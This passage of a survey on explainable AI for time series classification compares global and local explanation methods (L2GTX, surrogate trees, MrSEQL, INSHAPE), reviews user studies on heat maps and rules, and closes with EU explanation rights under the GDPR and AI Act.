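| CBF | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.519 | 0.502 |

Across all settings, the scores range from 0.59 to 0.79 for the FCN and from 0.50 to 0.83 for the LSTM-FCN. They hardly change with p, and the researchers conclude that L2GTX can compress its explanations without losing faithfulness.

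The formula does not support that conclusion. R² comes from the local explanations, which LOMATCE computes before any merging, and does not include the merged clusters, their importance, or the means and standard deviations. Merging can change the score only by changing which series L2GTX picks, so the score would barely change however much information merging destroyed. Swapping the Arabica and Robusta summaries would not change it. The table does show that the local explanations are of middling quality. On CBF, the linear models account for only about half of the variation in the LSTM-FCN's outputs.

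One could test the class summaries by giving a person or a simple program only those summaries and some new series, and asking which class the network assigns to each series. The program could check which of the listed events a series contains, add up their importance for each class and choose the class with the higher total. The share of series on which it agrees with the network would measure the quality of the summaries, and it should fall when merging blurs events together. One would also need to compare this share with the result of always naming the more common class. The merged pulse summary would do badly on this test because its range of 50 ± 22 includes the rises at steps 40 and 60 but misses those at 20 and 80.

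Tests like this already exist for other kinds of data. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) also merges local explanations from the bottom up, but it scores each merged collection by its size and how well it imitates the model. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) cites a method named GALE for checking how well combined local explanations describe a model's overall behaviour. Mekonnen's 2025 research plan included a comparison with other methods based on drops in the classifier's performance, but the L2GTX experiments do not include this comparison.

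### Imitating the classifier with a decision tree

A surrogate tree can explain a network globally without using local explanations. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, count the events of each group in every test series, as LOMATCE does in altered copies of one series. They train a decision tree on these counts to predict the network's output rather than the true label. Agreement is the share of series for which the tree and the network give the same class, so it measures the explanation itself, unlike L2GTX's score. Robustness is the share for which the tree's output stays the same after a small change to the series that does not affect the network's output. The table gives the averages for the FCN.

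| Dataset | Agreement | Robustness | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 3 | 10 |
| GunPoint | 0.88 | 0.64 | 4 | 12 |
| FordA | 0.84 | 0.76 | 8 | 42 |
| FordB | 0.87 | 0.77 | 8 | 42 |

The agreement is well above what guessing would give. About two thirds of ECG200 belongs to one class, and the other datasets are balanced. But each run on ECG200 and GunPoint measured agreement on only about 15 series. The robustness scores are more worrying. On GunPoint, about a third of the small changes that did not change the network's output did change the tree's, so the tree often responds to changes that the network does not.

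The trees are also harder to read than they look. One ECG200 rule assigns a heartbeat to the heart attack class if "increases from time 70 to 71" is at most 12.5 and "decreases from time 23 to 29" is at most 3.5. The tree works with counts, so the first condition means the heartbeat contains 12 or fewer rises from that group. A dozen separate rises cannot fit between steps 70 and 71, so the group must cover a much longer stretch, and the rule shows only its centre.

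*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) warns that trees have to grow deep and large to imitate complex models, which defeats their purpose. A tree's size depends heavily on what it can test. A tree that can test the highest value on channel 1 reproduces the pulse detector exactly with one test, while a tree that can test only single values needs a chain of 100 tests, one for each step.

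A short tree can nevertheless imitate the detector on a limited dataset. Suppose the data contain only flat series and the five kinds of pulse. A tree that checks whether channel 1 exceeds 0.5 at steps 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 always gives the same output as the detector on these data. But it would output "no pulse" for a spike at step 5.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity, giving the same predictions as the model, from internal fidelity, reaching them in the same way. The five-question tree has perfect external fidelity on its dataset but poor internal fidelity. The paper's method explains forests of decision trees, including forests that test how closely a series matches a shapelet. It builds a short list of rules from the forest's own branches, so the rules stay close to how the forest works.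 A neural network has no branches, so the internal fidelity of its explanations is much harder to check.

### Weights that apply to every series

Some classifiers can be explained without imitating them, because the same list of weights explains both the whole model and each prediction. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues, 2020) presents one such classifier, MrSEQL, which turns a series into text and classifies the text with a linear model.

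MrSEQL turns a time series into words by sliding a window along it and standardising the values inside. It cuts the window into 16 equal parts, averages each part and replaces the average with one of four letters, depending on whether it is below −0.67, between −0.67 and 0, between 0 and 0.67, or higher, so each window becomes a 16-letter word. MrSEQL repeats this with windows of several lengths, because short windows capture details and long ones capture trends.

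The features are all the strings of letters that occur inside these words. There are too many to list, so the training algorithm searches them selectively. A string never occurs more often than a shorter string it contains, which lets the algorithm rule out groups of longer strings at once. A logistic regression then gives each selected string a weight, whose sign shows which class the string supports and whose size shows how strongly.

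To explain one prediction, MrSEQL finds every place in the series where a string occurs and divides the string's weight equally among them. A string with a weight of 0.06 that occurs three times adds 0.02 at each place. Adding up these contributions from all the strings gives a heat map. The global explanation is the full list of weights and the local explanation is the part of the list that applies to one series, so the two cannot contradict each other. Because the strings can match at any position, they are better suited than L2GTX's clusters to events whose position varies between series.

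On GunPoint, the map highlighted a small bump at the start of a gun draw and, for pointing, a dip at the end where the hand passes the missing holster. On Coffee, it highlighted the parts of the spectrum associated with caffeine and chlorogenic acid. Le Nguyen and colleagues also used a motion sensor on one foot to record about 600 jumps by ten people, who jumped normally, bent their legs in the air or stumbled on landing. MrSEQL highlighted the moment of bending and the stumble. It also marked a difference in the first landing spike that was new to the specialist who reviewed the results.

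The full list of weights is less readable than the maps. The ten GunPoint strings that the researchers show, such as "cbaab" in 42-step windows, have absolute weights between 0.054 and 0.066. No string dominates, so a reader who knew only the top few could not predict the model's output. Because MrSEQL standardises its windows, it ignores height and could not learn the pulse detector's threshold. A single string describes only one window, so the model cannot represent the order of two distant events.

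On 85 public datasets, the best version was on average 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping. ResNet, a deep network, was 6.5 points more accurate than the same classifier. But the best version also uses words built from frequencies, which the researchers did not know how to draw understandably. Their explanations come from a version that uses only the words described above. On the jumps, this version misclassified 12.3% of the raw recordings, and 2.8% after the researchers cropped them and adjusted them to equal length.

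### Shared patterns from selected segments

INSHAPE, published in May 2026, combines a classifier that is explainable by design with a merging step. It first cuts each series into segments where its behaviour changes, using an algorithm that adds a boundary only if it improves the fit enough to justify a fixed penalty. One network, the selector, then examines each segment separately and gives it a probability of staying. A random draw with that probability decides whether it does. The predictor, a second network, receives the series with zeros in place of every dropped segment and outputs the class. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

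classification error + λ × number of time steps kept,

where λ sets the price of showing more of the series.

*INSHAPE* reports an average accuracy of 84.1% on 128 univariate datasets, where the method kept an average of 2.4 segments covering 49% of each series. On 30 multivariate datasets, its accuracy was 74.3%, and it kept 1.5 segments covering 55%. It was more accurate on average than the shapelet-based classifiers in the comparison, but SoftShape, which also uses the parts it marks as unimportant, came within 0.1 percentage points on the univariate datasets.

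On 18 datasets, the default setting reached 86.8% accuracy while showing 48% of the series. That is a lot to read, but showing more did not help. A much higher penalty for boundaries gave long segments that covered 82% of the series, and accuracy fell to 79.0%.

The predictor uses only the kept segments, but like XEM's window, they are not always a sufficient part, because changing a dropped segment could make the selector keep it. The choice of segments might also leak the class, although a selector that examines one segment at a time can leak less than one that reads the whole series.

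The class-level explanation comes after training. INSHAPE collects the kept segments from all training series of a class and groups them into 5 to 15 clusters by dynamic time warping. The centre of each cluster becomes a shared pattern, and near-duplicates are removed. INSHAPE then matches every kept segment to its nearest shared pattern and computes, for class c and pattern k,

frequency(c, k) = (segments of class c matched to k) / (all kept segments of class c).

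In ECG5000, which has five classes of heartbeat, the summaries for classes 0 and 4 both include pattern 1 early in the beat. Later, class 0 mostly has pattern 12, while class 4 more often has pattern 5. The patterns lie in or near the main spike, where cardiologists look for abnormal beats. INSHAPE groups the segments by true label, so, as with the class formulas in *Guided by Stars*, the frequencies describe the labelled classes and not the classifier's predictions.

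The INSHAPE paper tests the merged patterns directly. Each kept segment was replaced with its nearest shared pattern, stretched or compressed to the same length, and the rest of the series was set to zero before classification. Average accuracy on the 18 datasets was 81.5%, compared with 86.8% for the original segments. The shared patterns therefore retain most of what the predictor needs, and the five-point drop roughly measures what merging loses. This is much better evidence than L2GTX's score, because worse patterns would have lowered the result. However, the test keeps the position, length and number of each series' own segments, so a reader who has only the patterns and their frequencies has much less information than the predictor had. The test also measures accuracy, whereas agreement with the original predictions would measure faithfulness more directly.

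### What a class summary loses

A summary of a class is most likely to miss rare patterns. Suppose a network assigns 5% of the recordings in a class on the basis of electrical noise. If L2GTX draws 15 series from that class, the chance that none of them is one of these recordings is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. With 30 series, it is still 21%. A developer would most want to find these cases, and a summary that misses them would make the network look better than it is. INSHAPE uses all the training series, but the INSHAPE paper plots only the three most frequent patterns for each class, so a rare pattern would not appear in its plots either.

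Subgroups within a class are harder to notice because they look like ordinary variation. If half of the series have a decisive peak at step 20 and the other half at step 80, merging the two gives a peak at step 50 ± 30. Keeping them apart gives two entries, but a list of events does not show whether the class needs both peaks or either one. Formulas can show this by joining alternatives with "or", as *Guided by Stars* does.

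*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) offers another solution for tabular data. It fits a local explanation to each input and penalises differences between the explanations with weight β. At β = 0, every input keeps its own explanation. As β grows, the explanations merge into groups and finally into one for the whole dataset. A user can stop at a level where the subgroups are still visible. Applying this to time series would require a way to recognise the same event at different positions.

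Subgroups matter in medicine because patients differ. The INSHAPE paper notes that abnormal heartbeats vary widely between patients in shape and timing, so a fixed pattern for a class may miss what is characteristic of one patient.

Interactions can disappear even if every series is typical. INSHAPE uses two synthetic datasets to show that standard shapelet classifiers miss them. In the first, every series has one upward and one downward peak, each 11 steps long, and the upward peak comes first in one class and second in the other. In the second, the classes differ only in whether the peaks are 20 or 50 steps apart. With shapelets 11 steps long, four classifiers that measure only how closely a series matches each shapelet scored between 50% and 55% on both datasets, close to guessing.

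INSHAPE's predictor can use the order of the kept segments and the distance between them, because the zeros preserve their positions. The class frequencies include neither. If the selector keeps both peaks in every series, both classes are summarized as 50% upward peaks and 50% downward peaks. Similarly, patterns 1 and 5 dominate both class 3 and class 4 on ECG5000. The classifier may distinguish these classes by the order, timing or combination of the patterns, but a reader could learn little about this from the frequencies.

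## What users can do with each kind of explanation

INSHAPE's class frequencies are too coarse to predict how the classifier will label a new series, but they would be enough to check whether an ECG classifier uses the main spike of the heartbeat. The table matches five common tasks with the granularity and information they need. These matches are based on what each kind of explanation contains, because few researchers have tested them with users. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it, such as electrical noise.

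| Task | Granularity | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check or contest one decision | Local | The place, the value or shape there, and what would have changed the decision |
| Find a recording error | Local | The channel and the time window |
| Find a shortcut | Class-level, with local examples | A recurring pattern and how often the model relies on it |
| Approve a model for use | Global | Patterns or rules, their exceptions, and how often they match the model's output |
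| Learn about the domain | Class-level | Patterns or formulas that hold for the true classes |

### Tasks that concern one series

A doctor checking one diagnosis needs a local explanation, because a class-level one may list features that this patient's recording does not have. *Explainable AI for ECGs* describes a neural network from the University of California, San Francisco, that diagnoses heart conditions and uses LIME to highlight the parts of the ECG behind each diagnosis. Highlights may be enough for a cardiologist, who can see the values on the trace and knows which shapes to expect there.

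To contest a decision, a user also needs to know what would have changed it. *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models* (Meng, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that reads 48 hours of data from four sensors and predicts whether a machine will fail. An engineer who suspects a false alarm would want to know which reading triggered it and how different that reading would have had to be to prevent it. A counterfactual shows this directly, for example as a lower vibration curve for which the classifier predicts no failure.

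But a counterfactual describes the classifier, not the machine or the patient. Meng suggests that if lower blood sugar would have changed a prediction of disease, physicians might prevent the disease by managing the patient's blood sugar. That works only if high blood sugar helps cause the disease. If it is just an early symptom, treating it could change the prediction without helping the patient.

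An explanation that people use in a dispute should be repeatable. Meng ran LIME twice on one smartwatch recording that a classifier had identified as someone writing the letter E, and LIME highlighted different parts of the recording each time.

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built an interface for checking an ECG prediction without a heat map. It shows the most similar recordings and lets users edit the ECG to see how the output changes. Editing can answer questions that highlighting does not, such as whether the model responds to a T-wave's height or its length.

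Finding a recording error takes the least information. AIhub's *Applying explainable AI algorithms to healthcare* (2022) shows a heat map for an ECG that a model predicted to be low quality. If the map highlights one lead, a nurse could check that electrode and repeat the recording while the patient is still there. The nurse doesn't need a threshold or a pattern, because a fault is often easy to see once the nurse knows where to look. A heat map from a diagnostic classifier is less useful for this because it highlights noise only if the classifier relied on that noise.

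### Tasks that concern a class or the whole model

A developer looking for a shortcut needs to know how often the model relies on it, and a heat map of one series cannot show that. In the ECG5000 heartbeats, for example, the last ten steps can contain artefacts from resizing. If a heat map highlights those steps in one heartbeat, the developer could replace them in every heartbeat and count how many predictions change. Local explanations are still useful for finding possible shortcuts, especially ones that affect only a few series.

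Höllig (2025) points out in *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations help users notice false correlations and missing data but do not let them correct the model. This matters in industry, where data are often scarce and noisy and workers know things the data do not contain. Höllig therefore combines explanations with further training, so experts can correct the model through its explanations.

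Anyone approving a model needs a global explanation, because the model will be used on series that nobody has recorded yet. They also need tests on varied data, which explanations cannot replace. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) trained a network that classified single heartbeats with 98.3% accuracy on one dataset. In their example of left bundle branch block, a conduction disorder, the heat maps highlighted the widened main spike, as a cardiologist would expect. When they added recordings from a second dataset to the training and validation data, accuracy fell to 73.5%. The first model's accuracy and heat maps gave no warning of this drop.

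The input can also lack the evidence a model needs. Beck and John's network receives only 0.6 seconds around each heartbeat. An atrial premature beat comes earlier than expected, which is hard to see without the preceding beats. Even on the first dataset, almost half of the beats the network labelled atrial premature belonged to other classes. A heat map can only highlight parts of those 0.6 seconds, so it cannot show that the useful information lies outside them.

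Some users want to learn about the domain, such as heartbeats or movements, rather than about the classifier. They need an accurate classifier and patterns that hold for the true classes. STELLE's class formulas suit this task, and so did Le Nguyen and colleagues' heat maps of jumps, which drew a specialist's attention to an unfamiliar difference in the landing. A heat map can suggest such a finding, but the user needs a description of the shape or value to state it and new recordings to confirm it.

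### What people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people without machine learning expertise to compare styles of explanation. They ran four studies, on images, text, audio and ECGs, and collected 4,970 responses from 455 online participants. Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and participants chose the better explanation. The ECG study used a network that sorts heartbeats into five classes, and compared three kinds of heat map with an explanation by example, which shows the training heartbeats that produce activity inside the network most similar to the input's.

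| Explanation of the ECG prediction | How often participants chose it when it was available |
|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ (heat map) | 42.0% |
| Saliency map (heat map) | 40.4% |
| SHAP (heat map) | 32.8% |

Participants also preferred examples for images and audio, but for text they preferred LIME's highlighted words. This fits the idea that people like highlights when they can understand the data being highlighted. Most participants could not read an ECG, so the researchers had to give them the true label before asking whether the prediction was correct.

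People can prefer a less faithful explanation. Jeyakumar and colleagues report that the heat maps sometimes highlighted flat stretches of the ECG instead of the spikes, and they suggest that people like an explanation less when it highlights something they would not focus on themselves. But a model may rely on a flat stretch, as one GunPoint classifier relied on a missing dip. People would probably like a faithful heat map of that classifier less than an unfaithful one that highlighted the movement.

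Similar examples reassure users, but like prototypes, they do not show which of their properties matter for the classification. They also expose training data, which is a problem if the data are other patients' recordings.

Clinicians may prefer different explanations from the public. Beck and John surveyed five clinical stakeholders about two ways of explaining a detected arrhythmia. One was a heat map, and the other showed the recorded ECG, a counterfactual that the model would classify as normal, and the average signal for the predicted arrhythmia. All five preferred the heat map because it clearly marked the parts of the ECG that mattered most to the model.

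Five people are too few to settle the question. The two studies also compared different explanations, since Beck and John did not offer similar examples and Jeyakumar and colleagues did not offer counterfactuals. Neither study asked participants to do anything with the explanations. Beck and John found that some of their heat maps did not match clinical reasoning. For one kind of premature beat, which doctors generally recognise by a missing or inverted P-wave, the maps highlighted a trough elsewhere.

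### What helps people predict the model

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's output from heat maps. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree curves of 200 time steps. Each curve was a random walk with a 30-step peak (class A) or valley (class B) added at a random position. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heat map to find the added one.

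The researchers simulated a classifier whose output always matched the added peak or valley, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They then shifted the highlighted stretch sideways for some groups, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. Each participant made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap of heat map and true location | Participants | Correct predictions without feedback | Participants who could describe the rule |
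|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Even with perfect heat maps, many people did little better than guessing, though 23 of the 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. With 70% overlap or less, nobody predicted more than 15 outputs correctly. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, so the study does not show whether small errors in the heat maps matter.

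Errors of this size seem to be common in real heat maps. Two stretches of equal length that overlap by 70% have an intersection over union of 0.54, and at 55% overlap it is 0.38. In the XCM test on artificial data, the two networks' time maps scored 0.65 and 0.40. The comparison is only rough, because those maps covered too little of the signal rather than being shifted in time.

The heat maps also showed participants only where to look, so they had to work out for themselves that the direction of the bump decided the class. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas, not the curve. An explanation that named the event, such as LOMATCE's "peak", would have made this step easier, but the researchers did not test one. They also had no group without heat maps, so they could not tell whether the poor heat maps misled people or just didn't help.

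People's ratings of their own understanding were a weak guide to how much they understood. With perfect heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although their predictions were close to chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with perfect heat maps, and even there the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. A satisfaction survey would therefore probably not have revealed that the heat maps were wrong.

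The curves were deliberately abstract so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Cardiologists might do much better with real ECGs because they know which shapes to look for. But they might do worse at predicting the model's output if they assume it uses the same signs they do.

### How length affects reading

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how long people take to use explanations made of rules. The rules described which food or medicine suits imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted what the system would recommend, checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules, or decided whether changing one observation would affect the answer. Of 900 people recruited, 367 met the researchers' criteria, mainly by passing practice questions.

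Each new concept defined in the rules added about six seconds to the time participants took to answer correctly, so correct answers took over 20 seconds longer with five concepts than with one. Each extra line added only about one second. Repeating a condition in several lines made no clear difference. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers asked participants to put accuracy before speed.

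People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it applied than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. Explanations such as INSHAPE's refer to numbered patterns, so a reader who sees "pattern 12" has to look up its shape. Drawing the shape in place might be quicker for the reader, even though it takes more room.

Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to make predictions, and they got more of them wrong. People can work out from a rule what would have changed a decision, but this is harder than applying the rule. A counterfactual shows this directly, which is a good reason to offer one to someone who wants to contest a decision.

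It is unclear how far these results apply to time series. Lage and colleagues tested rules of up to ten lines written in ordinary words, not formulas like STELLE's. Baer and colleagues highlighted a stretch of about 15% of the curve in every group, so their study does not show whether a shorter or longer highlight would have helped. No one has measured how the length of XEM's windows affects the people who read them.

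### A tool for moving between all series and one

Finding a shortcut requires both an overview and a close look at single series. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* presents a tool that supports both. The tool first computes attributions for every series with up to nine methods and ranks the methods with hiding tests. It then draws the overview, in which each series is a point, and can colour the points to show wrong predictions. It makes similar plots for the raw data, for transformed data such as frequencies, and for the activity inside the network.

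Clicking a point opens the series with its heat map. The user can drag individual values up or down, smooth the surrounding curve, or replace a stretch with its average. The tool can also find similar series or generate a counterfactual with Native Guide. It adds altered series to the overview.

Two signal processing engineers gave feedback while the researchers developed the tool. They examined a network that detects abnormal engine noise in the FordA dataset with 89.3% accuracy. Each recording has 500 time steps. The engineers were surprised that the attributions formed clear groups by predicted class. They opened one series near the boundary and noticed that different attribution methods highlighted different parts of it.

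The researchers then found that changing single time steps with high scores did not change the prediction, but lowering the values in a whole region around one of these steps did. They suspected from this that the network associates lower values with normal engines. The heat maps had not shown this because they mostly marked isolated time steps and did not show the direction of the effect. The researchers had expected the attributions to mark whole regions, and they list this mismatch as one of the lessons of the project.

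The engineers' idea about the whole model was still a guess based on one series. When the researchers later made the same edit with a more accurate network (92.8%), the prediction did not change, so the two networks appear to rely on different patterns. To confirm the idea even for the first network, the engineers would have had to lower the same kind of region in many series.

The overview could also mislead. The tool can produce more than 100 plots, and it hides or shrinks those that separate the classes poorly. This saves time, but users mostly see the plots that make the model's classes look distinct. The evaluation consists of the engineers' feedback and worked examples, and did not measure whether the tool helps people find errors faster or more often than a simpler display would.

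### Do patterns reach a broader audience?

Fauvel and colleagues consider an explanation better if more people can understand it, and their broadest user category includes people such as policy makers. They rated the explanations from their three example classifiers as suitable only for domain experts, because the user has to judge whether the highlighted channels and time steps make sense. They suggest that a broader audience could understand patterns shared by the windows of a class, because these would summarise the key information.

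They did not test this with users. Baer and colleagues' results give it some indirect support, since many people who knew where to look still did not recognise the decisive feature, which a pattern would have shown them. But Lage and colleagues' results suggest that new concepts take time to absorb, and a policy maker may not know what a "multichannel sequence" or a shapelet is. Theissler and colleagues mention the term "quasi-explanations" for explanations that use terms foreign to their readers' field. The formula "F[30,40] (x₁ ≥ 2.156)" would be a quasi-explanation for most people, although it ranks higher in the framework than a heat map.

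Patterns in the same category can also differ in how readable they are. "The heart rate rises and then falls" and a formula with 102 parts can both describe an ordered pattern, but only the first suits a broad audience. L2GTX's summaries of peaks and falls are among the more readable explanations, but they have not been tested with users either.

Other claims about audiences have equally little support. Meng argues that importance scores suit AI experts and counterfactuals suit the general public, but bases this on the kind of information each provides, not on a user test. Jeyakumar and colleagues have the most direct evidence about lay people and time series, and their participants preferred whole examples, which the framework has no category for. No study has yet given the same people heat maps, shapelets, examples and counterfactuals for the same time series classifier and compared how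 well each helps them predict its output.

### What European law asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company whose automated assessment had led to a customer being refused a mobile phone contract. According to the judgment, people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have led to a different result, may be.

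The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency and human oversight, as Höllig notes. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, as many ECG classifiers would be. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so that date may have changed.

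Both rights mainly call for a local explanation, because they concern a decision about one person, together with a general description of the procedure. Neither requires giving that person a class-level explanation. An unexplained heat map would probably not satisfy either right, since most people could not work out from it what the system did with their data. The people who oversee a high-risk system must recognise when it is going wrong, so they also need to know what it generally relies on.
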